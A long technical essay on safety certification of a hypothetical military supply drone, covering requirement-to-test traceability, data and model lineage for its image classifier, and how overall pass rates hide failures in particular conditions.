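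*Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes how trace links decay as software evolves. It also discusses the "Big Freeze", in which assessment costs so much that developers find it hard to change a product after certification. Up-to-date links can reduce that cost by showing which evidence a change affects. If the links are out of date, the programme must repeat most of the assessment or guess which evidence is affected.

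### Evidence that tracing helps

Maintaining these links takes a lot of work, and for years nobody had published an evaluation of whether the benefits justified it. *The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) summarises a controlled experiment that Mäder ran with Alexander Egyed. They gave 71 participants real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects, with trace links for only half of the tasks. Participants sketched their solutions on paper so that programming skill would matter less. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

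This is good evidence that links help people find their way around unfamiliar software, but it covers only part of what a certifier wants to know. The participants did not have to create or maintain the links, so the time saved does not account for that work. They also planned changes to software rather than judging whether it was safe.

Patrick Rempel and Mäder followed this up with a study of medium-sized and large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how far the links supported a particular development activity and compared this with the number of defects. Mäder reports that traceability had a significant effect on the defect rate. The direction of this effect fits the experiment, but Rempel and Mäder observed existing projects rather than assigning links at random. Careful teams may record more links and make fewer mistakes, in which case adding links to a careless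 project would help less than the comparison suggests.

Real projects often fall well short of complete tracing. Rempel describes an analysis of the trace information that companies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration for medical device approval. Every submission tried to follow the agency's guidance, yet almost all had serious deficiencies. Some links and whole trace paths were missing, other links were redundant, and some connected items at such different levels of detail that the purpose of the link was unclear. These companies knew that a regulator would read their submissions, so a defence certifier has little reason to assume that a contractor's matrix is sound just because the contract required one.

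Rempel's explanation is that projects rarely plan their tracing and often add it as an afterthought. People also make the links by hand, and their mistakes often go unnoticed. An engineer who fills in a matrix shortly before a review has to reconstruct why each test exists, and may link a test to whichever requirement looks closest.

### When the test does not check the requirement

A matrix with no empty cells can still be wrong. *Leveraging AI for Automated Requirement to Test Alignment in Automotive Embedded Systems* (Sjölander and Svantesson, 2026), a master's thesis written at Volvo Cars, uses the term "alignment gap" for a link whose test does not exercise what the requirement intends. In its invented example, a requirement allows at most 100 milliseconds for a response, but the test waits 150 milliseconds before checking, so a system that took 140 milliseconds would pass. T1 had the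 same fault after the programme tightened H1.

Sjölander and Svantesson interviewed four practitioners with 8 to 15 years of experience. All four relied on people to judge whether a test covered its requirement. One said that even with a standard process, manual review could never guarantee complete accuracy. Another said vehicle variants and configurations multiply too fast for anyone to test them all. A car company may have tens of thousands of links between requirements and tests, and checking each one means reading both and understanding the system well enough to compare them. The thesis does not estimate how common gaps in test coverage are.

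One tool uses a language model to read a requirement and its test and rate each line of the test. In its evaluation, faults were introduced into the tests from 46 real pairs, and each version was run three times. A fault counted as detected if the altered line received a worse rating than the original.

| Fault introduced | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong signal, with selected background information | 63.5% |
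| Wrong function call, with all background information | 54.8% |
| Small change in meaning, such as a slightly different expected value | 36.2% to 45.4%, depending on the background information |

Each rate has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. The tool did worst on small changes in meaning, which are also easy for a human reviewer to miss. The rates may overstate how well the tool works, since the model's ratings varied from run to run and some of the drops could be due to chance. But the tool used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model chosen partly for its low cost and speed, and a stronger model might well do better.

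The tool rated the unaltered pairs between 2.5 and 2.7 on average, on a scale where 2 means poor coverage and 3 means sufficient. These results are harder to interpret, because either the tool was too strict or some of the tests in use at the company had gaps. Expert ratings of the same pairs would have shown which, and Sjölander and Svantesson acknowledge that a fuller evaluation would need them. When they paired requirements with tests at random, the average fell to about 1.1, so the tool could at least detect a link that was completely wrong.

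Eight practitioners also tried the task, four with the tool and four without. Those who used the tool reported a lower workload, 48.5 against 63.25 on a 100-point scale, but rated their own performance about the same. The groups were small and varied, so the difference is only suggestive. Several participants doubted that they could trust the tool's reasoning, and some thought that a user who did not know the system would struggle to check it. For a safety requirement, a tool like this can suggest which links to read first, but someone who understands the system still has to read them.

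### What a completed compliance table proves

The collision-avoidance project shows that a tidy record can leave many questions unanswered. Zrelli and colleagues' table lists all nine DO-178C objectives for checking the output of coding and integration as 100% fulfilled, and all 44 test cases passed. The team did substantial work to reach these results, correcting ambiguous requirements, bringing the code into line with a recognised coding standard, and linking the code's functions back to the system requirements.

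The table also marks as fulfilled the objective that the output of software integration is complete and correct, but the team says it did not fully carry out the integration phase and has yet to test the whole system. Two more objectives concern a file of parameter data that the team had not yet generated. The table lists no linked artifacts for any of the three. The 100% figures are in a column headed "Placeholders", which suggests that they measure whether someone has filled the slots set aside for documents, not whether those documents support the objectives.

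Coverage was also incomplete, which the count of 44 passed tests does not show. In the first run, the tests executed 62% of the statements and 39% of the decision outcomes in the file that chooses the avoidance manoeuvre. Some of the unexecuted code consisted of support functions that a modelling tool had generated. These may be harmless, but Level B requires the developer to cover such code or explain the gap. The team expected more specialised tests to improve the figures.

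A reader can find problems in some of the requirements without running any code. One low-level requirement calls for "at least X updates per second", and another sets accuracy limits of Y metres and Z metres per second. Nobody had replaced the letters with numbers, so no test could show that the code meets these requirements. The table still marks compliance with the low-level requirements as fulfilled.

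The requirements also appear to contradict each other on detection range. Under a high-level requirement, the system must detect cooperating aircraft at a range of at least 20 nautical miles (about 37,000 metres). One low-level requirement repeats this figure, but another accepts a detection range only if it is between 0.2 and 3,000 metres. Either the software rejects a sensor that has the required range, or "detection range" means different things in different requirements. The team ran a formal model of all the low-level requirements and found no conflict. But according to the printed logs, the checks used 4-bit integers, which run from −8 to 7, so the model probably never compared the two distances directly.

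The project was a demonstration of a method, and its paper openly says that some phases were unfinished. A certifier who saw only the compliance table would not know that. It takes a few minutes to choose a safety requirement, read its wording, open the linked test and compare the expected result. For the drone, H1 and T1 would be a good place to start, because a missed time limit there could kill someone.

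## Extending the trace to data and trained models

The trace matrix for the abort code covers only what happens after a "person" label arrives. If the image model labels a frame "no person" while someone is lying in the snow, every test in that matrix still passes and the drone still lands. System requirement S1, aborting when a person is in the zone, therefore needs a second branch that covers the model and its training images.

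### Where the chain breaks

In this branch, S1 leads to a requirement on the model, but the usual next link is missing because training sets the model's parameters and no low-level requirement specifies them. A presentation by the committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the resulting design as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

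Structural coverage doesn't help either. Every image exercises all the neurons (the small calculating units of a neural network) to some degree, so a single test image can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

Only a statistical link remains between S1 and the trained model. Engineers can measure how often the model succeeds on a sample of approaches and infer how often it will succeed on similar ones, but they can't identify the parameters that satisfy S1. If the programme office tightened the limit from 1% to 0.5%, the developer would have to change the data or the training and then measure again.

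A study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), shows how hard it is to predict a model's behaviour from its data. It examined small neural networks that estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from simulated camera images. One network was trained on about 45,000 images from each of four conditions: morning, afternoon, overcast and night. Its error at night was 15.7, against 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions, even though night had slightly more images. A network trained only on the night images did even worse at night, with an error of 21.6, so the daytime images had apparently helped.

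### Does traceability fail altogether?

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight software, studied the problem in two reports. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN) appeared in March 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), covers work that finished in 2021. Both reports argue that because the old link is lost, data and training should come under the same discipline as code.

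In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) argues that the structural requirements of DO-178C cannot transfer to AI systems themselves, but can transfer to the written documents that govern them, such as the standing instructions a company gives to an AI agent. One reason Zietsman gives is that requirements do not specify a model's weights (most of its parameters), so the link between requirements and implementation is statistical. The other is that a model that samples its output may respond differently to the same input, so repeating a test cannot settle whether the model behaves correctly.

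Zietsman is right about the weights, but the point about sampling applies to language models that sample their outputs, not to the drone's image model. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of trained models as "neither random nor unpredictable". A tester can replay a frame in which the model missed something, reproduce the miss, and check whether a retrained model corrects it.

The other links in the trace are also still useful when one is lost. Zietsman acknowledges that the draft aviation standard replaces code traceability with records of data and model lineage, but objects that this leaves the governing documents unexamined. That may be a real gap for AI agents, because none of the 34 governance documents in Zietsman's sample specified when it would need review. The evidence is limited because Zietsman designed the scoring scheme, as the paper acknowledges, and because the drone's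 image model takes no written instructions. An expiry condition is still useful here. For example, a data requirement written for desert outposts should require review before the drone flies to a mountain outpost.

### The records that replace the missing link

The replacement chain has eight items: requirement, operating domain, data requirement, dataset version, training run, model version, converted model on the target hardware, and test result. Each link between them needs its own record. Several of these records use a fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file.

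| Link | Record needed | In the landing example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement to operating domain | Which conditions each limit covers | S1's 1% limit applies in dust or snow |
| Operating domain to data requirement | How much data each condition needs, why, and who agreed | 2,000 pictures of people for each kind of dust or snow |
| Data requirement to dataset version | Picture counts by condition, sources, labelling rules, rejected pictures | Dataset D2 |
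| Dataset version to training run | Dataset fingerprint, training code, settings, random starting values | Run R9 |
| Training run to model version | Fingerprint of the parameters, and why the developer chose this model over other candidates | Model M4 |
| Model version to converted model | Conversion tool and settings, target hardware, comparison of outputs | Flight model F4 |
| Converted model to test result | Fingerprint read from the drone, software build, conditions and outcome of each approach | Misses among the approaches flown in dust or snow |

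EASA gives similar guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it asks developers to document the whole process from raw data to the deployed model, so that auditors can confirm which dataset and training setup produced the delivered model.

Some links in the trace can be checked much more firmly than others. A computer can do much of the checking between the dataset and the installed model by comparing fingerprints. But fingerprints cannot show whether 2,000 pictures of people in snow are enough, or whether snow is the right thing to count. Those questions arise when assumptions about the system's operation have to become requirements on data and networks. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on this step. A certifier with little time should probably focus on it.

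### From a safety target to requirements on a model

Flight trials can check the 1% limit, but a developer comparing candidate models also needs to know how well a model must perform on images. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York developed a method for working this out in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025). They used the example of a car that keeps itself centred in a motorway lane. A model finds the lane markings in camera images, other software tracks the lane, and a controller steers.

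They write requirements at four levels:

- **System:** the car stays within the safe part of the road, with a chance of failure below one in 100 million per hour.
- **Perception:** the estimate of the car's sideways position is not wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames.
- **Machine-learning component:** limits apply to missed markings, to false ones, and to how long errors may last.
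- **Model:** accuracy is at least 0.889, recall is above 0.910, and precision (the share of detections that are real) is above 0.995. There is also a limit on position error.

The York team's template for component requirements adds three things that ordinary requirements leave out: the number of inputs used to judge the model, the permitted probability of failure, and the required confidence. If the drone takes ten pictures while it can still abort, a requirement in this form might read: "In dust or snow, when a person is in the zone, at least one of the ten frames shall be labelled 'person', with a failure probability of at most 1%, at 95% confidence."

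The method also divides the operating domain into parts. Engineers start with one set of conditions, such as a sunny motorway, write the model's requirements for it, and then add rain and other variations until the parts cover the whole domain. They record which conditions they exclude as irrelevant, so that a reviewer can challenge the choice. Each link in the York trace table points to a written justification.

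Tracing those justifications shows that the method is valuable but unfinished. To allow for errors that persist from frame to frame, the team calculates that the model may be wrong on at most 2.7% of frames, an accuracy of 0.973. It then adopts 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. The team justifies this figure as a balance with other safeguards and offline validation results, but gives no calculation. Letting test results influence the limit is risky in itself, because the requirement can drift towards whatever the model already achieves.

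The 2.7% figure is also doubtful. One can reproduce it by assuming that the chance of an error grows by 5% with each frame and multiplying the chances for all 143 frames. On that assumption the chance passes 100% at the 76th frame, which is impossible. The recall and precision limits rely on the same 2.7%, so they don't match the accuracy requirement beside them. The position error requirement caps the average squared error at 0.66 metres, but squared errors are measured in square metres, and an average can hide one large mistake.

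The York team defers its full derivations to a later paper, which may resolve some of this. The published case is a good example of how to lay out a trace, but not a source of numbers for other cases. Its great advantage is that readers can find the weak step, which they could not have done if the table had listed only 0.889 next to the safety target.

### Data for dust and snow

The York paper leaves requirements on datasets to future work, but one of Paul and colleagues' low-level requirements applies to training data rather than code. It requires the data to include altered copies of images that cover all known variations that can affect the output, except deliberate attacks. They mark it as a derived requirement and link it to the hazard of the runway system sending dangerously misleading steering data. The data requirement is the right place for that link, but it can't be tested until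 someone lists the known variations.

For the drone, the programme office and the developer agree that the training data must contain at least 2,000 pictures of people in each of the three kinds of dust or snow in the domain table. They also record why. In earlier experiments, the model improved little beyond that number. Counting each picture once, the first two versions of the dataset look like this:

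| Pictures of people | Required | Dataset D1 | Dataset D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust in the air | 2,000 | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| Snow falling | 2,000 | 900 | 2,000 |
| Snow on the ground | 2,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| **Total** | **6,000** | **6,400** | **9,100** |

D1 has more than enough pictures in total, but most come from one desert exercise. It would have met a requirement for "6,000 pictures in dust or snow". Because the actual requirement sets a minimum for each condition, the developer has to collect 2,700 more pictures in snow. Training run R9 then uses D2 to produce model M4.

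### Checking the model that flies

M4 must still be converted to run on the drone. Developers train on large computers, while the drone carries a small one with little memory and power. To make the model fit, a conversion program may store its parameters as 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals, merge some calculations or remove parts of the network. The flight computer may also resize camera images slightly differently. Each change can shift the model's output a little. If M4 gives a half-buried soldier a "person" score of 0.52 and the threshold is 0.50, a drop of 0.03 means the system misses the soldier.

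Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the move from the development environment to the operational one. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's objectives require developers to document every transformation and demonstrate that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. NASA (2024) also says that the step from trained model to executable version needs evidence.

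Testing the converted model is essential, but flying is expensive, and the trials will cover only a few hundred approaches in each stratum. The developer may have checked M4 on many thousands of pictures, but those results count as evidence about the drone only if the converted model behaves the same way. Paul and colleagues therefore verify a network twice against the same data, once after training and once on the target hardware or a suitable stand-in.

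The two models have to be compared separately on each stratum. Suppose the first conversion of M4 changes the label on 30 of 5,000 comparison pictures, and 24 of those 30 show people in snow whom M4 detected and the converted model misses. If the comparison set has 400 pictures of people in snow, the conversion has lost detections in 6% of them, yet a summary might call the two models equivalent because only 0.6% of all labels changed. The developer converts M4 again, keeping the most sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. The new version, F4, differs from M4 on two pictures, neither of which shows a person.

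An update to the conversion program could also change F4, even if M4 stays the same. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, covers the qualification of software tools. According to Zietsman, a change to a qualified tool triggers requalification, with an impact analysis to decide how much of the earlier evidence still holds. If only the tool's environment changes, the applicant has to show that the new one is equivalent.

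### Reading the result back

Testers fly the drone with F4 installed on 200 approaches in dust or snow, with a person or dummy in the zone. The drone fails to detect the target in time on 12 of them. This 6% failure rate is six times the limit, so the drone fails S1 in this stratum even though its dataset met the data requirement.

The trace helps to explain the 12 misses. In 10 of them, a dummy was lying on snow. The team searches D2 and finds that only 35 of its 2,000 pictures of people on snowy ground show anyone lying down. The domain table covers "a person in any posture", but the data requirement did not mention posture. The developer had met that requirement, so the mistake was one link higher in the trace, between the operating domain and the data requirement.

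The team adds a minimum for each posture, tells the safety engineers, and collects new pictures. It keeps the trial pictures out of the training set so it can still use them for testing. These steps do not guarantee a better model, since Paul and colleagues' network had plenty of night images and still did badly at night, and a camera may never distinguish white clothing from snow. If the next model also fails, the programme may need a heat sensor instead of a larger dataset.

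### The W-shaped process and its unfinished standard

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. The first CoDANN report added a second V for machine learning, which turns the drawing into a W. Applied to the drone, the steps run as follows:

1. Take the requirements for the image model from S1 and the operating domain.
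2. Collect, label and divide the data.
3. Choose the candidate networks, the measures of success and the training setup.
4. Train the candidates and select M4.
5. Evaluate M4 on test data, including where and how it fails.
6. Convert it to F4 for the flight computer.
7. Verify F4 on that computer, including its speed and memory use.
8. Check independently that the team used the right data throughout, then verify the requirements.

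Step 5, the middle peak of the W, has no counterpart in ordinary software development. It lets the team find a badly trained model before conversion adds a second possible cause of failure.

The draft standard ED-324, which SAE International publishes as ARP6983, builds on the same structure. It groups the model and the processing of its data into a "machine learning constituent", which engineers assess as one unit. For the drone, the constituent would include the code that crops and resizes each frame. Existing standards such as DO-178C still apply to the software that implements the model.

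ED-324 is behind schedule. A first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from that August, when the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, issued in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page showed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. As of early December, a defence contract can therefore cite at most a numbered draft, and should specify which one.

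Publishing ED-324 would not solve the drone's problem. The first edition stops at Level C and covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on Levels A and B, and that EASA will not initially accept machine learning in parts at those levels. The drone's contract sets Level A for the abort code, and a missed detection has the same fatal consequence as a failed abort. The programme can follow the W-shaped process and keep all its records, but it cannot claim that ED-324 covers the result. Civil experience is mostly with much safer uses. The FAA's early trial case was a Level D network, developed by Collins Aerospace, that recommends a cruising altitude to a pilot.

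A military programme cannot assume that civil data requirements fit. Capdevila Llompart (2023), in *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, argues that military aviation differs from civil aviation in its mission objectives, threat environments and certification frameworks. The thesis uses a camera system that guides air-to-air refuelling as its worked example and proposes a NATO standardisation agreement. These differences matter even for an unarmed drone. People at an outpost wear camouflage, and an enemy may fill the landing zone with smoke. A civil parcel service's dataset would contain little of either. A false abort also does more harm when the drone is carrying blood for a casualty.

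### Good records for a bad model

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that ED-324 emphasises the development process over the deployed model. The drone supports this concern, because it missed 6% of the people in dust or snow even though D2, M4 and F4 all had complete provenance records (records of where the data and models came from). Another developer might have only half of these records and still deliver a safer model.

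The FAA would have applicants write requirements for six characteristics of a trained model and show that the deployed system meets them. The six are the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the completeness of its data.

This is a sound objection to approving a model on its records alone, and a certifier who sees 12 misses in 200 approaches should refuse approval for dust or snow, however good the records are. But the test results depend on the records too, because without a fingerprint nobody can be sure that the model in the drone is the one that passed. Data completeness is also on the FAA's own list, and testing the deployed model cannot show which pictures it was trained on. If the 200 approaches had included no one lying down, the count of 35 pictures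 might have been the only warning.

Some inputs will appear in neither the records nor the tests. Paul and colleagues therefore require a safeguard for every failure condition they identify, either in the neural-network component or in the equipment that uses its output. Their runway system has three cameras, each with its own network, and the flight computer must announce a failure when all three position estimates disagree for ten cycles. This would catch one kind of fault, but if snow covered the runway, all three networks could produce the same wrong estimate. Paul and colleagues also concede that it is hard to prove that the list of failure conditions is complete.

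Another FAA-commissioned study, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), covers work that ended in September 2024. It assesses run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor checks the system during operation and can switch it to a safer behaviour, and it calls for new standards specific to AI. On the drone, a monitor could abort the landing whenever the camera image looks unlike anything in the training data. The monitor would need its own row in the trace matrix, next to H5, with a test in weather that is absent from the training images.

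## How an overall pass rate hides failures

The testers of flight model F4 could see its 6% miss rate in dust or snow because they reported those conditions separately. The developer's report on an earlier model, F3, had given only an overall pass rate of 96% across all conditions. The developer had trained F3 on dataset D1, which had few pictures of people in snow. In each of the 1,000 tests, the drone approached a landing zone with a person or dummy in it, and passed if it detected them in time to abort. We assume that every test was sound and that the developer scored them honestly.

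| Stratum | Tests | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Night | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| Dust or snow | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **960** | **96%** |

On clear days F3 barely met the 1% limit on missed detections. At night it missed 15% of people, and in dust or snow it missed more than half. The overall pass rate of 96% is below the required 99%, but it can make the shortfall look small. The developer could also raise the overall rate without improving the drone. Another 9,000 approaches on clear days, with the same 99% success, would bring it to 98.7%.

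### The overall rate as a weighted sum

An overall pass rate is the sum of each stratum's pass rate multiplied by that stratum's share of the tests. If *p* is a pass rate and *w* is a share, then for three strata:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃

For F3, this is (0.90 × 0.99) + (0.06 × 0.85) + (0.04 × 0.45) = 0.96.

The shares in this sum come from the test programme rather than from conditions at the outposts. If the supply troops expect 50% of their landings on clear days, 30% at night and 20% in dust or snow, the sum becomes (0.50 × 0.99) + (0.30 × 0.85) + (0.20 × 0.45) = 0.84. The drone would miss 16% of the people in its landing zones, four times the 4% that the developer's report implied.

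Software engineers call the expected mix of use an operational profile. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the same kind of sum to estimate how often an image classifier will be wrong. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the error rate in each, and weight each rate by the chance that the next input falls in that cell. They point out that an ordinary accuracy figure assumes the test data match real use. That may be untrue, because developers often collect balanced data so that a model learns every category.

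The expected shares are estimates, and Zhao and colleagues account for the uncertainty in them when calculating the final figure. Different shares can change that figure a lot. If the army sent the drone mainly to mountain outposts, with 30% of landings on clear days, 20% at night and 50% in dust or snow, the pass rate would drop to 69%.

Another option is to give every stratum equal weight. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook calls this a macro-average and the pooled version a micro-average. For F3's strata, the macro-average is 76% and the micro-average is 96%. By choosing the weights, someone could report any figure between 45% and 99% from the same 1,000 tests. The landing rule avoids the need to choose weights by setting a limit for each stratum.

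The sum works only if every approach belongs to exactly one stratum. An approach on a snowy night fits two, and the table above counts it under dust or snow. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, a 2026 paper on simulated research participants, recommends defining the groups before validation, according to the decision at stake, and reporting combinations of the most important attributes when there is enough data. Snowy nights would then have their own row in the table.

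Testers should also assign the stratum without looking at the outcome. Otherwise they could relabel a missed person in sleet as "heavy rain", which is outside the operating domain, excluding the failure from the results. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of laser sensors on cars, takes its weather labels from scene descriptions rather than the detector's output. It leaves out night scenes so that lighting does not also differ between its clear and rainy scenes.

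Splitting results by condition can still hide failures if one category combines different conditions. F3 passed 18 of the 40 approaches in dust or snow. If those 18 were the only approaches in dust, it failed all 22 in snow. Splitting also doesn't correct an unrepresentative sample. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that comparisons between groups may be invalid when selection bias has made the data unrepresentative.

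### Requirements with few tests or none

Pass rates often cover many requirements at once, which creates a similar problem. Suppose a campaign of 1,000 tests covers everything the drone must do, and 40 of the tests check S2, the safety requirement not to resume a descent onto a person. If the drone fails all 40 and passes everything else, the overall rate is again 96%. Failures on a requirement with 4% of the tests can never lower the overall rate by more than four percentage points.

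*BoardSafety* (2026) tested whether language models could judge the safe use of development boards (small circuit boards for building prototypes). Gemma-3-12B was right 69% of the time overall, but it correctly handled only 8 of the 41 cases that left out information it needed. The models often gave a definite verdict when they should have declined.

The abort code scored 100% with its helicopter rule untested because a requirement with no test does not affect the pass rate. Only four of the code's five high-level requirements had a test, so the programme should report 80% requirements coverage alongside the 100% pass rate.

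Reweighting cannot correct for untested conditions, because there are no results to weight. If the developer had flown no approaches in dust or snow, which account for a fifth of expected landings, the pass rate in expected use could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how the drone performed in those conditions.

A missing requirement can distort the score as well. All 1,000 of F3's approaches had someone in the zone, so needless aborts could not lower the score. Adding empty zones to the same score would instead hide failures to abort. If 9,000 approaches to empty zones were added and each normal landing counted as a pass, a drone with no camera would score 90%. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the more extreme example of a model that is 99.99999% accurate but useless, because it always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. The drone needs a separate requirement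 for needless aborts, with its own pass rate.

### What counts as a test

A pass rate is tests passed divided by tests run. People can apply that definition honestly and still get very different figures.

**Blocked and unrun tests.** The developer planned 100 approaches in dust or snow but flew only 40 before the weather cleared. F3 passed 18, which is 45% of the approaches flown and 18% of those planned. If the other 60 had been flown, the final rate could have been anywhere from 18% to 78%, so the report should list them as untested and include the reason. The reason matters because a test blocked by a fault in the drone, such as its computer failing to start in the cold, is a finding about the drone, while a test cancelled because of clear weather is not.

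Repeating failed tests and recording only the best result inflates the pass rate. Suppose the drone has a 45% chance of passing each approach in dust or snow, independently of the others. Allowing up to four repeats of a failed approach raises the recorded pass rate to 95%, because 1 − 0.55⁵ is about 0.95. Repeating a spoiled approach is fair, and so is testing again after a repair, as long as the old failure stays on the record.

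A waiver is a decision to accept a known shortfall. If the programme waived the 22 failures in dust or snow and dropped them from the count, the overall pass rate would rise to 960 out of 978, or 98%, even though the drone still missed 22 people. The waiver may be justified, but the report should show those tests as failures and mark them as waived.

A model's score can depend on whether the test counts pictures or whole approaches. Suppose a recorded approach has 40 pictures, and only the first ten come while there is still time to abort. A model that misses the person in those ten but finds them in the other 30 scores 75% by picture, yet fails the approach. A model that finds the person in just one of the first ten, and in no other picture, passes the approach but scores 2.5% by picture.

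Counting images also makes a test look bigger than it is. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested detectors on 3,316 frames of soldiers' surroundings, vehicles and people from a European Defence Fund project. The frames came from 80 videos, 13 of them filmed from the air. Frames from one video share the same place and weather, so the 654 aerial frames are much weaker evidence than 654 separate flights.

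### Severity weights and hard limits

An obvious remedy is to make dangerous failures count for more. In the campaign where the drone failed all 40 tests of S2, counting each of those tests ten times as much as an ordinary one lowers the score from 96% to 71%, which makes the problem hard to miss.

The weights work much less well when failures are rare. Suppose the drone fails only one of the 40 tests, but in that one it descends onto a person. A weight of ten gives a score of 99.3%, and a weight of 100 lowers it only to 98%. No weight can lower it below 97.5%, because the 39 passes get the same weight as the failure.

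A scheme that deducts points for each failure has no such floor, but good results elsewhere can still offset a descent onto a person. For an outcome that must never happen, the programme needs a separate rule that no score can override. S2 is such a rule, so one failure breaks it. The landing rule allows misses in 1% of approaches, so a single miss in 40 approaches does not show whether the system meets it.

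Limits on an overall rate have the same weakness as scores. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) evaluates a system that suppresses unnecessary alarms in intensive care while keeping its overall rate of unsafe suppressions within a set limit. With the limit at 5%, the system met it in all three runs. But the rate was 7.5% (16 of 213) where no usable pulse signal was available, against 2.9% (180 of 6,133) where all the signals were present. This did not break the system's guarantee, which did not cover subgroups. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the counts suggest, because the same events recur across the runs.

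A separate limit for protected cases can prevent the overall pass rate from hiding failures. In a simulation in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), an AI proposed changes to a formal specification, and two rules were used to decide whether to certify them. In settings where the proposals did well overall but too poorly on protected cases, the rule that checked only the overall result certified them in 100 out of 100 runs. The rule with an additional limit for protected cases certified none. This stricter rule certified better proposals, but it typically needed between about 1,200 and 4,200 protected cases to do so. Checking hard limits on rare conditions takes a lot of testing, which is one reason programmes are tempted to rely on the overall rate.

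### Real detectors, condition by condition

Published results for real detectors are worse than F3's collapse outside clear daylight. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three models that find people in aerial search-and-rescue pictures. They altered the pictures to simulate nine conditions at three levels of severity and kept each model's detection threshold fixed, as it would be in flight. The table shows how many people one model, YOLOv11, found in one of the two picture sets at the highest severity.

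| Condition | People found |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 89% |
| Rain | 86% |
| Glare on water | 67% |
| Standing water | 50% |
| Motion blur | 48% |
| Smoke | 39% |
| Muddy water | 19% |
| Firelight | 10% |
| Dust | 6% |
| Low light | 0% |

The average pass rate over the nine altered conditions is 36%, but almost none of the conditions has a rate close to that. At the most severe low-light level, which represents dim dusk rather than full darkness, all three models failed to detect anyone in either picture set.

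These conditions are simulated and their severity levels are not equivalent, so the exact ranking means little. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tested YOLOv11 on 300 real night pictures, where it found 2 of 759 people. Those pictures show city streets, unlike its training pictures, so darkness may not be the only cause. Even so, an 89% score in daylight does not justify flying these models at night.

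A condition's name can also be too vague. In the other picture set, which has much larger images, the same model found only 6% of people in heavy rain. Vinaykumar and Kamasani had scaled the simulated rain to the size of the image, so the streaks were longer relative to the people. A result for "rain" should therefore include the image size and the typical size of a person in the image.

Breaking down error rates by group can change what a government buys. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the face recognition software used with the Police National Database. *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* (Quinn) reports false match rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that these figures apply to a lower setting of the software, and that the Home Office has since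 bought a new algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias.

The best-known military example is Project Maven, the US programme that began in 2017 by using AI to search drone video. York (2024), in *NYT*, repeated Bloomberg's figures that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. These figures are now out of date. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says that the early models used in Ukraine were not adapted to snow or tanks, and that the US military gathered more data and retrained them.

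The Maven figures also show why percentages need counts. If the 60% includes snow, and snow made up a tenth of the images, Maven's rate in other conditions was about 63%. If snow made up a third, it was 75%. Without the number of images in each condition, a reader cannot tell which rate is correct.

### One line for each requirement and stratum

A better report on F3 would omit the overall pass rate. It would have a separate line for each requirement in each stratum where the programme must test it, even if there are no results. The severity categories are from MIL-STD-882E.

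| Requirement | Stratum | Planned | Run | Passed | Failed | Severity | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: Abort when a person is in the zone | Clear day | 900 | 900 | 891 | 9 (1%) | Catastrophic | None |
| S1 | Night | 60 | 60 | 51 | 9 (15%) | Catastrophic | None |
| S1 | Dust or snow | 100 | 40 | 18 | 22 (55%) | Catastrophic | 60 approaches; the weather cleared |
| S2: Do not resume a descent onto a person | Bench | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Catastrophic | Behaviour in flight |
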